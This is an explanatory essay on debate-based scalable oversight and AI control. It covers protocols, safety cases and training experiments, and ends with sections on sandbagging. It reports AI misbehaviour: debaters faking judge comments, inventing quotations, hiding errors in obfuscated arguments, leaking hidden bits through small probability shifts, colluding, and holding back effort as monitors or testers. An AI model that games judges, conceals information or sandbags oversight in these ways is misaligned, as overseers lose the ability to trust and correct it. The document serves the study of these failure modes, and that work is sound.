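Adding a second model lets debate settle harder questions. Alice can win a two-move debate if there is a statement she can make such that, whatever Bob replies, the judge sides with her. Each further pair of moves adds another "there is a statement such that, whatever the reply". If the number of moves can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect debaters can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer could answer with a polynomial amount of memory, even if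 it needed exponentially many steps.

Counting primes shows how a short debate can replace a very long calculation. There are six primes below 16, namely 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven. The rules require her to divide her total between the two halves of the range, and Bob chooses which half to dispute:

1. Alice claims four primes below 8 and three from 8 to 15. Bob disputes the three.
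2. Alice claims one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15. Bob disputes the two.
3. Alice claims one prime in 12 and 13, and one in 14 and 15. Bob disputes the second claim.
4. Alice claims that 14 is not prime and 15 is. Bob disputes the claim about 15.

The judge finds that 15 is 3 × 5, and Alice loses. If a total is false, at least one of its halves must be false too, so Bob can keep choosing a false half until only one number is left. If Alice had told the truth, he would have had no false half to choose. Doubling the range adds only one round, so a debate about all the 64-bit numbers would take 64 rounds, although there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ of them.

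The judge doesn't have to read the whole debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a debate in which Alice writes down the result of every operation in a computation and Bob then points to one that is wrong. If the computation has about a million (2²⁰) logical operations, the judge reads 20 bits to learn which one Bob means and three more to see its result and its two inputs. The paper proves that for essentially every question in PSPACE, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

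These theorems treat a model's advantage over people as extra computing power. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that the advantage more likely lies in facts about the world that a model has learned and people haven't.

A model might detect a pattern of fraud in years of payment data, but it is not obvious how a debate about that pattern could end in a claim that a person can check.

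### Obfuscated arguments

In the prime-counting game, Bob has to know which half of each count is false, and he may have to count the primes himself to find out. The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob can always do this. Real models have limited computing power, which a dishonest debater can exploit.

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano reported on tests of the game with human debaters and judges. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument, and at the time nobody had a remedy.

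Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two 300-digit primes. A standard test quickly shows both debaters that the claim is false, but it doesn't reveal the factors, and finding them could take far more computing than either debater has. Alice divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Bob knows that she is wrong about at least one range, but not which. He picks one, she divides it again, and they repeat this until one number is left. That number is almost certainly not a factor, so Alice wins even though both debaters knew her original claim was false.

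The judge can't solve this by ruling against Alice whenever Bob fails to find an error, because she could have made the same argument honestly if the number had been prime.

### Writing out every step

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) avoids obfuscation by making Alice write out all the work in steps that a person could check. Bob names one step, and the judge checks only that one. An honest Bob never faces a search harder than the original task, because he can redo the work and compare it with Alice's version step by step. If the work takes T steps, each honest debater needs time roughly proportional to T log T, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with T, so a judge would read no more sentences of a 1,000-page contract than of a ten-page one.

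People often disagree, so another version of the protocol treats each judgement as a probability. In one example, Alice reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn. She leaves one out and predicts that three quarters of people would find a serious flaw in it. If Bob objects, the organisers ask people about that study, and Alice wins if the share who find a serious flaw is close enough to three quarters.

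This version is efficient only if small errors in the probabilities have little effect on the final answer. An average of many people's opinions meets this condition, but a test of whether an odd number of them said yes does not, because one changed opinion reverses the answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also proved the theorem in Lean, with a slightly different protocol. The number of judgements needed is fixed but can be very large. With the constants in the published protocol, the organisers would need about 20 million opinions to settle one objection, even if the final probability never changed by more than the individual ones did. A tighter proof could presumably reduce this number.

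The bigger problem is writing the argument out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an argument can be short in a form an AI can judge but far too long to write out in a form a person can judge. Debaters would then have to break the short form into simpler claims as they went and explore only part of the long form, which makes obfuscation possible again.

### Making Alice find the error

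Prover-estimator debate, first published in 2025, keeps these recursive arguments but gives Bob an easier task. In the current version, described in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), Bob only estimates how likely each sub-claim is to be true, rather than having to find the false one. Alice then picks a sub-claim and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. If she is right, she earns a reward proportional to his error. That error is measured against Bob's own estimates one level further down, and at the last level against the judge's verdict.

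Suppose one of Alice's ten ranges contains a factor and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each of her ten claims a 90% chance of being true. Whichever claim she picks is probably true, so his estimate is off by only 0.1. If she hides the error the same way at the next level, his estimate there is off by only 0.01. She then earns almost nothing, so Bob now wins when nobody can locate the error.

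The new rules make it harder for an honest Alice to win. Suppose her argument needs 100 sub-claims to be true, and they all are. Bob can give each a 99% chance, which is nearly right, and still conclude that there is only a 37% chance that all 100 are true. Alice then has no large error to point to. She can be sure of winning only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes to the probabilities of the sub-claims change the conclusion only slightly.

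Alice may lose with a true but unstable argument, so the protocol gives up some completeness, but its soundness does not depend on stability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters might one day prove their mathematical sub-claims in Lean and debate only the rest. Their theorem needed a repair because an earlier preprint had defined stability incorrectly. Three of the current authors found and corrected the mistake.

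### Checking a sub-claim at random

The same three researchers and Brown-Cohen then designed a simpler protocol. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a claim about research papers. Suppose the payment company's model has written a study of card fraud that assumes thieves usually test a stolen card with a small payment. The company will accept the assumption if a majority of the 99 published papers on the subject are correct and support it.

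Alice says that 66 of them do, which is two thirds. If the majority claim is false, at most 49 papers really support the assumption, so she has misreported at least 17 of the 66. That is at least a sixth of all the papers. Bob needs no knowledge of fraud research to exploit this. If he picks one of the papers she cites at random, the probability that she has misreported it is at least

(1/6) ÷ (2/3) = 1/4

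Suppose instead that Alice cites only 50 papers. A single misreported paper could make her conclusion false, and a random check would have only a 1/50 chance of finding it. The rules therefore allow Bob to object that her argument is too sensitive, and she loses even if all 50 citations are accurate.

To measure sensitivity for any kind of argument, give each sub-claim a weight of zero or more. Any set of sub-claims whose reversal would change the conclusion must have a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity ρ is the smallest total weight, over all the sub-claims, that satisfies this rule. (Its full name is fractional block sensitivity.) In the first example, changing the conclusion means reversing at least a quarter of the papers that Alice cites. If those papers share a total weight of 4 equally, every such quarter has a weight of at least 1, so ρ is 4. (With exactly 99 papers it is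 slightly lower, at 66/17 or about 3.9.)

Bob picks a sub-claim with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, her false sub-claims have a combined weight of at least 1 out of a total of ρ, so he picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ, wherever she has hidden them.

If the judge cannot check a whole paper directly, Alice divides her claim about it into sub-claims, and Bob picks one in the same way. After d levels, Bob has at least a 1/ρᵈ chance of having reached a false claim that the judge can check, so he needs about ρᵈ debates to catch a lie. If each claim is divided into q sub-claims, checking everything would mean examining qᵈ claims. With three levels, q = 99 and ρ = 4, that is about 4³ = 64 debates compared with 99³ = 970,299 claims.

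The cost depends heavily on how strong a majority Alice can claim:

| What Alice claims | Lowest chance that one check finds a lie | Sensitivity ρ | Cost for three levels, ρ³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the papers support her | 1/2 | 2 | 8 |
| Three quarters do | 1/3 | 3 | 27 |
| Two thirds do | 1/4 | 4 | 64 |
| 60% do | 1/6 | 6 | 216 |
| 50 out of 99 do | 1/50 | 50 | 125,000 |
| All 99 steps of an argument are true, and the conclusion needs every one | 1/99 | 99 | 970,299 |

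In the last row, random checks save no work. Formal proofs have this structure, and so does the claim that a transfer function works for every amount. The company should therefore use a proof gate for such claims.

One debate has a 1/64 chance of catching a dishonest Alice, which is too low to rely on, but the company can repeat the debate. After 293 debates, each ending in one human verdict, the chance of having caught her is 99%. An honest Alice never loses if she knows the answers and has a stable argument.

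This calculation assumes that the judge's verdicts are always correct. If the judge wrongly rejected 1% of true claims, an honest Alice would have only about a 5% chance of getting through 293 debates without a loss. The company could tolerate a few losses, but a dishonest Alice might lose only one debate in 64. To tell the two apart efficiently, the judge's error rate would have to be well below one in 64.

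### The lower bound

Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol can do much better if it can only access human judgement by asking for verdicts. For example, a checker might ask for m verdicts on different bottom-level claims in a true argument with three levels and a sensitivity of 4 at every step. Some set of bottom-level claims would make the conclusion false if they were false, yet the checker has at most an m/64 chance of asking about any of them. If it asks about none of them, it cannot tell the false argument from the true one.

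With ten verdicts, that chance is at most 16%. A checker that accepts the true argument 95% of the time must therefore accept some false argument at least 79% of the time. To be right 95% of the time on both true and false arguments, it needs at least 58 verdicts. The bound holds even if Bob is honest and the checker can see the whole tree of claims.

The bound might not apply to a protocol that used knowledge of how people reach their verdicts. Li and colleagues doubt that anyone could use such knowledge the way classical proofs use a program's code, but they leave open whether some weaker kind of knowledge would help.

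### What each guarantee asks of the opponent

A dominant strategy serves a player best whatever the other player does. In Li and colleagues' protocol, honest play is dominant for both debaters. Bob can follow the same procedure whatever strategy Alice uses, because the weights depend only on the argument in front of him.

Prover-estimator debate has a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then chooses the best response. For every dishonest strategy Alice might use, some Bob can keep her reward low without much more computing power than she has, but a different strategy may require a different Bob. The proof shows only that a suitable Bob exists. It constructs him by a process that needs the true answers at every step, so nobody can run it, and training would have to find him instead. If an untrusted Alice changed her strategy after training, she would face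 a Bob adapted to her old one.

The two protocols also differ in which questions their guarantees cover. Li and colleagues prove worst-case soundness, so the chance of at least 1/ρᵈ applies to every false answer. Prover-estimator debate is sound only on average, over questions drawn from a fixed distribution. Its equilibrium theorem might guarantee, for example, that Alice answers at least 99.5% of questions correctly. If the payment company asked 10,000 questions a month, she could still get about 50 wrong, and an adversary would choose the 50 most profitable.

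Both guarantees concern only whether the answer is correct. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that debaters who play honestly can still disclose information through the transcript against their overseers' wishes. The guarantees also assume that Bob tries to win, which he would not do if he were colluding with Alice.

### One prover instead of two

In the protocol of Li and colleagues, Bob only computes weights and draws random numbers. For a simple rule such as a majority vote, the payment company could probably replace Bob with an ordinary program, and would then not need one untrusted model to expose another. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) takes a different approach, developing proofs that need only one untrusted prover.

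Classical interactive proofs already let a single prover convince a weak verifier of any true answer to a PSPACE question. But they rely on an exact mathematical description of the computation, and no such description exists for a step like "ask an expert whether this clause is fair". Theorists model the expert as an oracle, a black box that answers questions without revealing how it reaches the answers.

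Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no single-prover method works efficiently for every computation with an oracle. Suppose a result depends on 10,000 expert judgements and is wrong if any one of them is wrong. A dishonest prover could misreport any one of them, and the verifier would have to check them all to be sure of finding it, whereas in a debate Bob could point to the misreported one.

A single prover is enough if the computation is robust. It is ε-robust if its result stays the same even when someone changes up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers. To change the result, a dishonest prover must then misreport more than that fraction, and spot checks will probably find an example. One version of the protocol has three main steps:

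1. The prover lists every question to the expert with its answer, and sends the verifier a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list. The prover can't change the list afterwards without being found out.
2. The prover shows, by a standard cryptographic method, that the computation gives the claimed result with the answers on the list.
3. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random. The prover reveals them, and the verifier puts the same questions to the expert.

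With 10,000 judgements and ε = 1%, the verifier makes 200 checks. If more than 1% of the answers are false, the chance that the checks miss all of them is at most 13.4%, and two more rounds of 200 checks reduce it to about 0.24%. Spot checks work better here than they did for the company's code changes because no single answer can change the result. The company's random audit of 100 of its 10,000 changes had only a 1% chance of catching a single bad change.

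The fingerprint is secure only against provers with limited computing power. Chen and colleagues also give versions that are sound against any prover, but these require more communication and more work from the verifier. When the oracle's answers follow a low-degree polynomial, one question to the oracle is enough. A database can be encoded this way, but there is little reason to think human judgement can.

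They suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust, for example by having several people answer each question and taking the majority answer. This reduces the effect of honest mistakes but may not help against a dishonest prover. If all 10,000 judgements are essential and five people answer each question, the prover can change the result by misreporting only three of the 50,000 answers. A robust result needs many separate pieces of evidence, so that no single judgement is essential.

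Debate assumes that both models have the right incentives to debate, that they are equally able, and that one of them is truthful. Chen and colleagues consider these assumptions potentially unrealistic, and the single-prover approach drops them. But the verifier must not simply listen to the one remaining model. In experiments cited in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, judges were less accurate with a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time, than with two debaters. The verifier in Chen and colleagues' protocol accepts only if the checks succeed, regardless of how persuasive the model is.

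The protocol requires a complete description of the computation at the start, including when to consult the expert. Li and colleagues require only a rule for combining sub-claims, and Alice can develop her argument as the debate proceeds. The payment company could describe in advance how to review a contract, but probably not how to discover a new kind of fraud. Chen and colleagues leave open how to verify a task that nobody knows how to describe.

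## Whether training reaches the equilibrium debate relies on

The theorems about debate apply to debaters who play as well as possible. The payment company can't obtain such debaters directly, so it has to train a network by having copies of it argue, rewarding whichever copy the judge favours, and adjusting the weights to make the rewarded behaviour more likely. This training pushes the debaters towards whatever convinces the judge, which may be neither honest play nor an equilibrium.

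Learners can miss an equilibrium even in a simple game. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to choose each move at random with equal probability, but two players who always switch to whatever beats the opponent's last move can cycle through the moves forever. Debaters might also settle on a strategy that no small change in the weights would improve, although a very different strategy would beat it. Or they might reach an equilibrium of the game with the actual judge, who makes mistakes, rather than of the game in the theorem.

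### Four claims in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) work out what developers would have to show if they relied on debate training. Their example is an AI agent that does research for its developer in an offline data centre. The agent receives a question, does one or two weeks of human labour in about 12 hours, and sends back a paper. The developers then reset the data centre. The sketch mainly addresses the danger of sabotage by the agent, such as a paper with false results.

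The argument has four main claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to a global equilibrium, so that neither could do much better with any other policy.
2. Near such an equilibrium, the agent is wrong in at most a small fraction ε′ of cases.
3. Continued training during deployment keeps the error rate below a slightly higher limit ε.
4. An agent with error rate ε can't cause an unacceptable outcome in this setting.

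To support the equilibrium claim, the developers would first prove that efficient equilibrium players exist. They would then check that further training brings little extra reward, which suggests that the debaters have converged. Showing that they have converged near the global equilibrium is much harder. Buhl and colleagues point out that computers can quickly solve similar games when every strategy fits in a table, but they call this weak evidence because debate strategies do not fit in one. The developers also need assurance that the debaters did not deliberately underperform in training, which nobody yet knows how to provide.

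Developers can't easily test the claim that errors are rare directly, because they need debate most where they can't check the answers. The safety case therefore compares debate with an imaginary computation, M, which would write out every argument and counterargument and have a simulated human judge every branch. Irving, one of the paper's authors, divides the problem into two questions: whether all slightly perturbed versions of M are safe, and whether training for debate produces one of them. A theorem about the protocol can help with the second question, but the first depends on how people judge and on whether step-by-step argument leads to the truth. For example, a debater might use "risk" in different senses in two sub-claims. Judges who see only the claims at the ends of the branches might not notice, and prover-estimator debate, which the safety case assumes, has no rule against it.

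The model will face new questions in deployment, and it may behave differently once it believes that training is over. The developers therefore keep training it throughout deployment. They put every answer and action to a debate and retrain the model at regular intervals with the same rewards. The finished paper must pass several more debates before anyone uses it.

Last, the developers must show that the agent is very unlikely to take Z bad actions before the next reset, where Z is the number needed to sabotage a paper.

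### Why a low average does not exclude a disaster

Suppose a run has 1,000 actions, the agent makes errors in 0.5% of them, or five per run on average, and sabotage takes 20 errors. If errors were independent, only about one run in three million would contain 20 or more. But an agent that made no errors in three runs out of four, and 20 in the fourth, would have the same average error rate and could sabotage a quarter of its papers. Buhl and colleagues assume the worst about the effect of each error, and they reset the data centre so that errors can't build up from run to run. The calculation also needs a limit on how errors cluster within a run, and the average error rate doesn't provide one.

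A single harmful action needs no clustering at all. Buhl and colleagues also give a version of their argument in which the total loss is at most of the order of

ρk√T + ρε′T

where ρ is the most that one decision can lose, k is the delay before retraining and T is the number of decisions. The first part is the cost of adapting to new situations, and it grows more slowly than the number of decisions. The second part comes from errors that remain after training, and it keeps growing in proportion. With ε′ at 0.5% and 10,000 refund decisions that can each lose at most $100, the second part is $5,000. For 10,000 decisions that could each lose $100 million, it is $5 billion. Retraining the model afterwards would not bring the money back.

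Buhl and colleagues therefore limit their argument to low-stakes settings, where a few errors do little damage. One of their ideas for extending it beyond those settings is to debate candidate actions before the agent takes any of them. They conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques.

Even research in a sealed data centre may not be low-stakes. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers developers who combine many AI-written papers to judge whether their next model is safe to deploy. If ten papers share a mistaken assumption, the developers may count them as ten independent pieces of evidence and deploy a dangerous model. Resetting the data centre after each paper would not prevent this, because every run makes the same mistake.

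### Debate training on mathematics problems

In August 2026, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test of whether debate training works in practice. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* studied reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn rewards without doing what the rewards were meant to encourage. The researchers trained one model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to play both Alice, who solves a problem, and Bob, who criticises her solution. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which received no training. It voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the remaining share.

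The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The researchers knew the answers but used them only to measure accuracy, except in one comparison run where they trained Alice directly on the answers. In the main baseline, Alice faced the same judge without Bob.

| How the researchers trained Alice | Peak accuracy on new problems | Accuracy after the peak |
|---|---|---|
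| Judge's verdicts, without Bob | 72.6% | Fell |
| Judge's verdicts, with Bob | 74.7% | Stayed roughly level |
| Correct answers | 77.3% | Stayed roughly level |

Bob's presence closed about 45% of the gap between the judge's verdicts and the correct answers. The two-point gain is small, and its certainty is overstated because the statistical analysis treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. The experiment had only three baseline runs, four debate runs with different settings, and one run with correct answers.

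Bob made a more impressive difference after the peak. Without him, Alice learned to insert comments made to look as if they came from the judge or an opponent. When training was 30% complete, about 90% of her solutions contained such comments. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500, and the judge accepted more and more wrong answers. With Bob, the judge's reliability held roughly steady for much longer. That added stability would matter a great deal for advice on loans, where the company has no answer key to help it decide when to stop training.

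Debate needed more training steps to reach its peak. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two-player training stable, and only about half of each batch trained Alice to solve problems.

They also tested whether the players had stopped improving by matching each Alice against Bobs from slightly earlier and later in training. After about 40% of the training, the win rates changed little and showed no clear cycles. This suggests that training had settled, but testing only against opponents from nearby stages can't rule out that a very different strategy would win. In a separate experiment, Bob learned from correct answers to tell good solutions from bad ones reasonably well. When his reward instead depended on convincing the judge of the truth, he improved only slowly. A debater may therefore be able to recognize a wrong answer but fail to convince the judge that it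 is wrong.

An attempt to train prover-estimator debate itself was less successful. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, used models with one to eight billion parameters on questions about long texts. In the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed near 60% and the prover hardly changed. Guan and Hou conclude that incentives that are right at equilibrium may not be ones a model can learn from. That may be true, but their experiment is weak evidence for it, because the models often failed to break a claim into relevant sub-claims and so weren't really playing the game the theorem describes.

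### Critics who hack the judge

In DeepMind's early runs, Bob could write as much as he liked. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post about the same experiment, that his critiques grew longer, he won on almost every problem, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. The researchers solved this by penalising critiques above a limit, which they set at 50, 100 or 150 words in different runs. Kenton and colleagues warn that debaters will probably hack the judge unless developers restrict them somehow. A drawback of the limit is that a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain.

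Bob still used capitals and bold type and announced catastrophic flaws. By the end of training, instructions to be honest and confirm correct solutions made no difference, because attacking earned him more reward. When the researchers weakened the judge, he invented quotations from Alice's solution. Letting Alice reply brought her accuracy nearly back to the level reached with the stronger judge, but she also started using capitals.

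Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare Bob to a highly motivated defence attorney. They plan to deploy only Alice's first answer, so Bob may lie as long as his attacks train her to give correct ones. This is a reasonable defence of debate as a training method, but it is less reassuring if the payment company wants to hold a debate about a particular answer, because a judge who gives in to shouting can't tell the company whether that answer is right.

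Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy*, found a stronger version of this behaviour on easier mathematics problems. Alice's accuracy rose during training, but the judge increasingly rejected her correct answers. In the longer debates, Bob learned to agree with her at first and attack her in his final turn, when she could no longer reply. Wells and colleagues present the results as preliminary because the plotted runs used a single random seed.

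These experiments complicate the safety case's claim about equilibrium, because if the best strategy against a particular judge is to shout, training closer to equilibrium makes the debate worse. DeepMind's word limit improved the game, but the researchers found it by trial and error, and a stronger model might still hack the judge in 50 words.

It is also unclear how much the critic's own training contributes. In *Debate with self play best of n optimization* (2026), optimising both sides gave no measurable benefit over optimising Alice against a fixed critic. Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary runs that using a fixed critic was no better than using none. The two experiments may not conflict, because the first selected the best of several outputs and did not update the models' weights.

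### Errors that debaters can seek out

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found with several pairs of models that debate helps a weak judge only if the judge is capable enough to begin with (*When does debate help a weak judge?*). People also make systematic errors, and one source of these is confirmation bias (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, *Confirmation Bias*).

One safeguard is to assume that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions and to require arguments that would survive that many errors. UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* proposes a rule of this kind, which lets Bob overrule the judge's answers on a limited fraction of questions. But the error rate depends on which questions are counted. Suppose the payment company's advisers misjudge 1% of the questions that customers normally ask. Trained debaters choose which sub-claims reach the judge,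 so they might steer most debates into that 1%. The company can see which questions its debaters produce, but it still has to find out how often people answer them correctly.

### What debaters can learn from verdicts

Debaters may learn poorly even from a perfect judge. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, published in November 2026, asks whether debaters can learn the right answers from a judge's verdicts, as well as whether a judge can certify an answer. The debaters don't know in advance how the judge will respond to their arguments. In each round they receive a question, propose an answer, argue about it and see the verdict, but nobody tells them the true answer. The theory counts the wrong answers they propose in T rounds.

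In one example, Alice and Bob debate the same yes-or-no question for T rounds. Alice has two arguments. If she uses the decisive one, the judge rules correctly whatever Bob replies. If she uses the other, the judge adopts whichever answer Bob's reply supports. Alice begins with a random answer and a random argument, and keeps any combination that wins. With probability 1/4, she begins with the wrong answer and the indecisive argument. If Bob's reply supports her answer, she wins, and they repeat the same mistake in every round, so the expected number of mistakes is at least T/4. If Bob always supports the opposite answer, she soon abandons every losing combination, and the expected number is at most 1.5.

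Bob should oppose Alice, but minimising his worst-case losses gives him no reason to. He loses every round against a perfect Alice whatever he does, so all his strategies have the same worst case. The paper therefore measures his regret, which counts only the losses he could have avoided. It proves that the number of wrong answers is at most Alice's regret plus Bob's.

This bound can still be very loose. In a second example, Alice can't predict which argument will work on each new question, so her worst-case regret is T/2 even with the best strategy. A strategy that also keeps guessing on a question she could have learned has the same worst-case regret, and it can produce T/2 wrong answers. Debaters who cooperate to find the truth make at most one mistake. The paper suggests that developers explore cooperative training. This is risky with an untrusted model, because nobody knows whether the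 debaters would cooperate to find the truth or to mislead the judge.

Wrong verdicts make learning harder still. Suppose the best cooperative debaters can make at most d mistakes with a perfect judge. The paper constructs cases in which k wrong verdicts raise this to the order of k × d. With d = 20, 100 wrong verdicts could cause on the order of 2,000 mistakes. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees an answer after each attempt, 100 corrupted answers add about 100 mistakes plus terms that grow more slowly.

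Real training may do far better than these constructed cases, and DeepMind's debaters did improve with an imperfect judge. Buhl and colleagues expect the judge's random errors to average out over training, but the theory doesn't support this in general. In one of its examples, wrong verdicts chosen at random cause, on average, at least one and a half times as many mistakes as there are wrong verdicts.

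### What the judge learns besides the verdict

Even if training succeeds and the debaters reach the correct verdict, they may still have a choice about how to get there. If the payment company asks whether its fraud rules are too weak, Alice could prove that they are using cases from one bank or cases from another. Both sets of cases are true and sufficient, but her choice may determine which bank the company stops trusting.

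*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, published in September 2026, quantifies this freedom for the protocol in which Alice writes out every step and gives a probability for uncertain ones. To convey one hidden bit, Alice moves each probability very slightly up for yes or down for no. Bob can't object to a small enough shift, because an honest estimate from a limited sample would also be slightly off.

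The trade-off comes from theorems, not from an experiment. If a computation's final probability moves by no more than the individual probabilities do, Alice can shift every estimate by up to 1/2,400, or about 0.04 percentage points, with almost no effect on the result. If an honest debate would end in her favour 90% of the time, she still wins between 88.7% and 91.4% of the time. The information she conveys grows with the number of steps times the square of the shift. With a shift of 1/2,400, conveying most of the bit takes on the order of six million steps. A shift ten times larger would need a hundredth as many, but Bob would almost certainly challenge it and win.

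The paper also proposes a defence that lets Bob challenge the average of Alice's errors over many recent steps, since honest errors tend to cancel but a steady shift does not. With a window of 256 steps, he can catch a shift of 1/2,400. Alice's chance of winning with that shift falls to at most 1 in 150, while an honest Alice with a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time. However, the judge has to check more steps, and smaller shifts still go undetected. Alice could also reverse the direction of her shifts in an agreed pattern so that they average to zero.

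Buhl and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in their safety case. A debate about whether a paper contains untrue claims might miss a paper that is subtly misleading even though all its claims are true.

### What a proof gate does not have to show

A proof gate's soundness doesn't depend on whether the model's training converged. A badly trained model would get fewer functions through the gate, but not worse ones. In a debate, bad training can leave Bob unable to expose Alice's errors, so it can let wrong answers through as well as block right ones.

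The evidence for a proof gate also lasts longer than the evidence for debate. Once the kernel has accepted a proof, later changes to the model don't affect it. The safety case for debate depends on continued training, which keeps changing the debaters, so the developers have to keep showing that the debaters are still near equilibrium.

Better rewards would not remove this difference. In DeepMind's experiment, training on the correct answers still left Alice wrong on almost 23% of new problems, because training changes how often a model is right without checking any particular answer. If each answer had required a proof, a sound gate would have rejected every wrong one.

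If the company uses the protocol of Li and colleagues, an ordinary program can sometimes take Bob's place. When it does, soundness doesn't depend on training, though it still depends on the judge's verdicts.

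## What is lost when a model withholds effort

An untrusted model can cause trouble just by withholding effort. Many researchers call this deliberate underperformance sandbagging. It reduces completeness, because the scheme never receives good work that it would have accepted. Whether it also harms safety depends mostly on what the scheme does when the model stays silent. A proof gate accepts nothing if the model submits nothing, but a change goes through if a monitor raises no alarm, and an answer stands if a debater raises no objection.

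### A hundred tasks behind a proof gate

Suppose the payment company has 100 functions to write, each with its own specification, and will install only code that passes the gate. The untrusted model tries them first. A trusted fallback, such as an older and weaker model, then tries whatever is left and solves 40% of it. If the untrusted model proves k functions correct, the company ends up with

k + 0.4(100 − k) = 40 + 0.6k

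A model that proves 90 functions brings the total to 94. If the same model chooses to prove only 20, the total is 52. If it proves none, the total is 40, which is what the company would have without the model. No invalid work gets through in any of these cases.

These totals assume that the fallback finds the leftover functions no harder than the others. An adversary could choose its 20 from the 40 that the fallback can solve anyway. The total would then be 40 instead of 52, even though the model would appear to have done a fifth of the work.

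In Philipp's checking system, the verdict "not certified" does not show whether the solver was right. The company should treat a missing proof the same way. If it threw out existing code because the model had failed to prove it correct, the model could get good code removed by withholding effort.

### When a missing proof is dangerous

The fallback may itself be risky. Suppose the company is short of time, so its engineers write the leftover functions by hand and install them without proofs. They still complete 40% of what is left, but each function they write has a 2% chance of a serious fault. When the model proves 90 functions, the engineers write four, and the expected number of serious faults is 0.08. When it proves none, they write 40, and the expected number is 0.8. By withholding proofs, the model increases the expected number of serious faults tenfold, even though the gate works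 perfectly in both cases.

Rejecting new code is safe only if the old code is safe to keep running. If thieves are stealing $50,000 a day through a flaw in the current transfer function, a model that withholds the fix for a week costs the company $350,000.

A model can also choose which valid work to hand over. It might prove 90 functions that speed up payments and none of the 10 that screen for fraud. Or it might know several functions that meet a specification and submit the one that leaks customers' balances. The company could ask for several solutions and pick one at random, but the model would still choose which solutions to offer. Buhl and colleagues have a similar worry about research papers, where errors that are harmless individually may add up to something harmful. They were working on a method called "unexploitable search" to deal with this.

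### Safety against usefulness in AI control

Under AI control, the company decides how suspicious a change must look before anyone acts on it. With a lower threshold, the monitor flags more changes, but the engineers can still audit only 100 a month. The company can have the trusted fallback redo the other flagged changes from scratch. If the fallback again succeeds 40% of the time, the company loses 0.6 of a change on average for every honest change it redoes.

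The table shows this trade-off for a month with 10,000 changes, assuming that audits are always correct. The escape rates are invented for the example, except for the 40% used earlier.

| Changes flagged | Chance that a bad change escapes | Changes completed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40% | 10,000 |
| 500 | 20% | 9,760 |
| 2,000 | 5% | 8,860 |
| All 10,000 | 0% | 4,060 |

In the last row, the company has almost stopped using the untrusted model. The best choice among the other rows depends on how much damage a bad change would do. If each completed change is worth $100, lowering the threshold to flag 500 changes instead of 100 costs $24,000 a month. If a bad change would do $10,000 of damage, the lower threshold saves $2,000 per attempt, so it pays for itself only if the model makes at least 12 attempts a month. If the damage would be $1 million, one attempt a month is enough.

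A model that withholds effort completes fewer changes at every threshold. It could also work worse under strict rules than under loose ones, which would make the strict rules seem to reduce output more than they do and tempt the company to relax them.

Developers face a related trade-off when they train the model. In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model. According to ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a balance between keeping a model within the scope of its task and avoiding "laziness" when the task gets difficult. The new model was less lazy than its predecessor, but it fell short on staying within scope and telling users what it had done.

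### Monitors and testers that hold back

Withheld effort is directly dangerous when the company relies on an untrusted model to check or test something. AISI describes it as typical to have one frontier AI agent monitor another. If the monitor misses bad changes it could have caught, more of them get through. If it makes an effort only on the bad changes the company planted as a test, the measured catch rate will also be higher than the real one.

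A tester that holds back has the same effect. Suppose the company asks an untrusted model to attack its defences, and the model could get 40 out of 100 attempts through but deliberately gets only ten through. The company believes it catches 90% of bad changes when it catches 60%. It expects to lose $1,000 from each attempt to do $10,000 of damage, but the true figure is $4,000. It might therefore let the model handle changes that could each do $40,000 of damage, which would raise the true expected loss to $16,000 per attempt. If the model held back to the same degree over 1,000 attempts instead of 100, the company would only become more confident in the wrong number.

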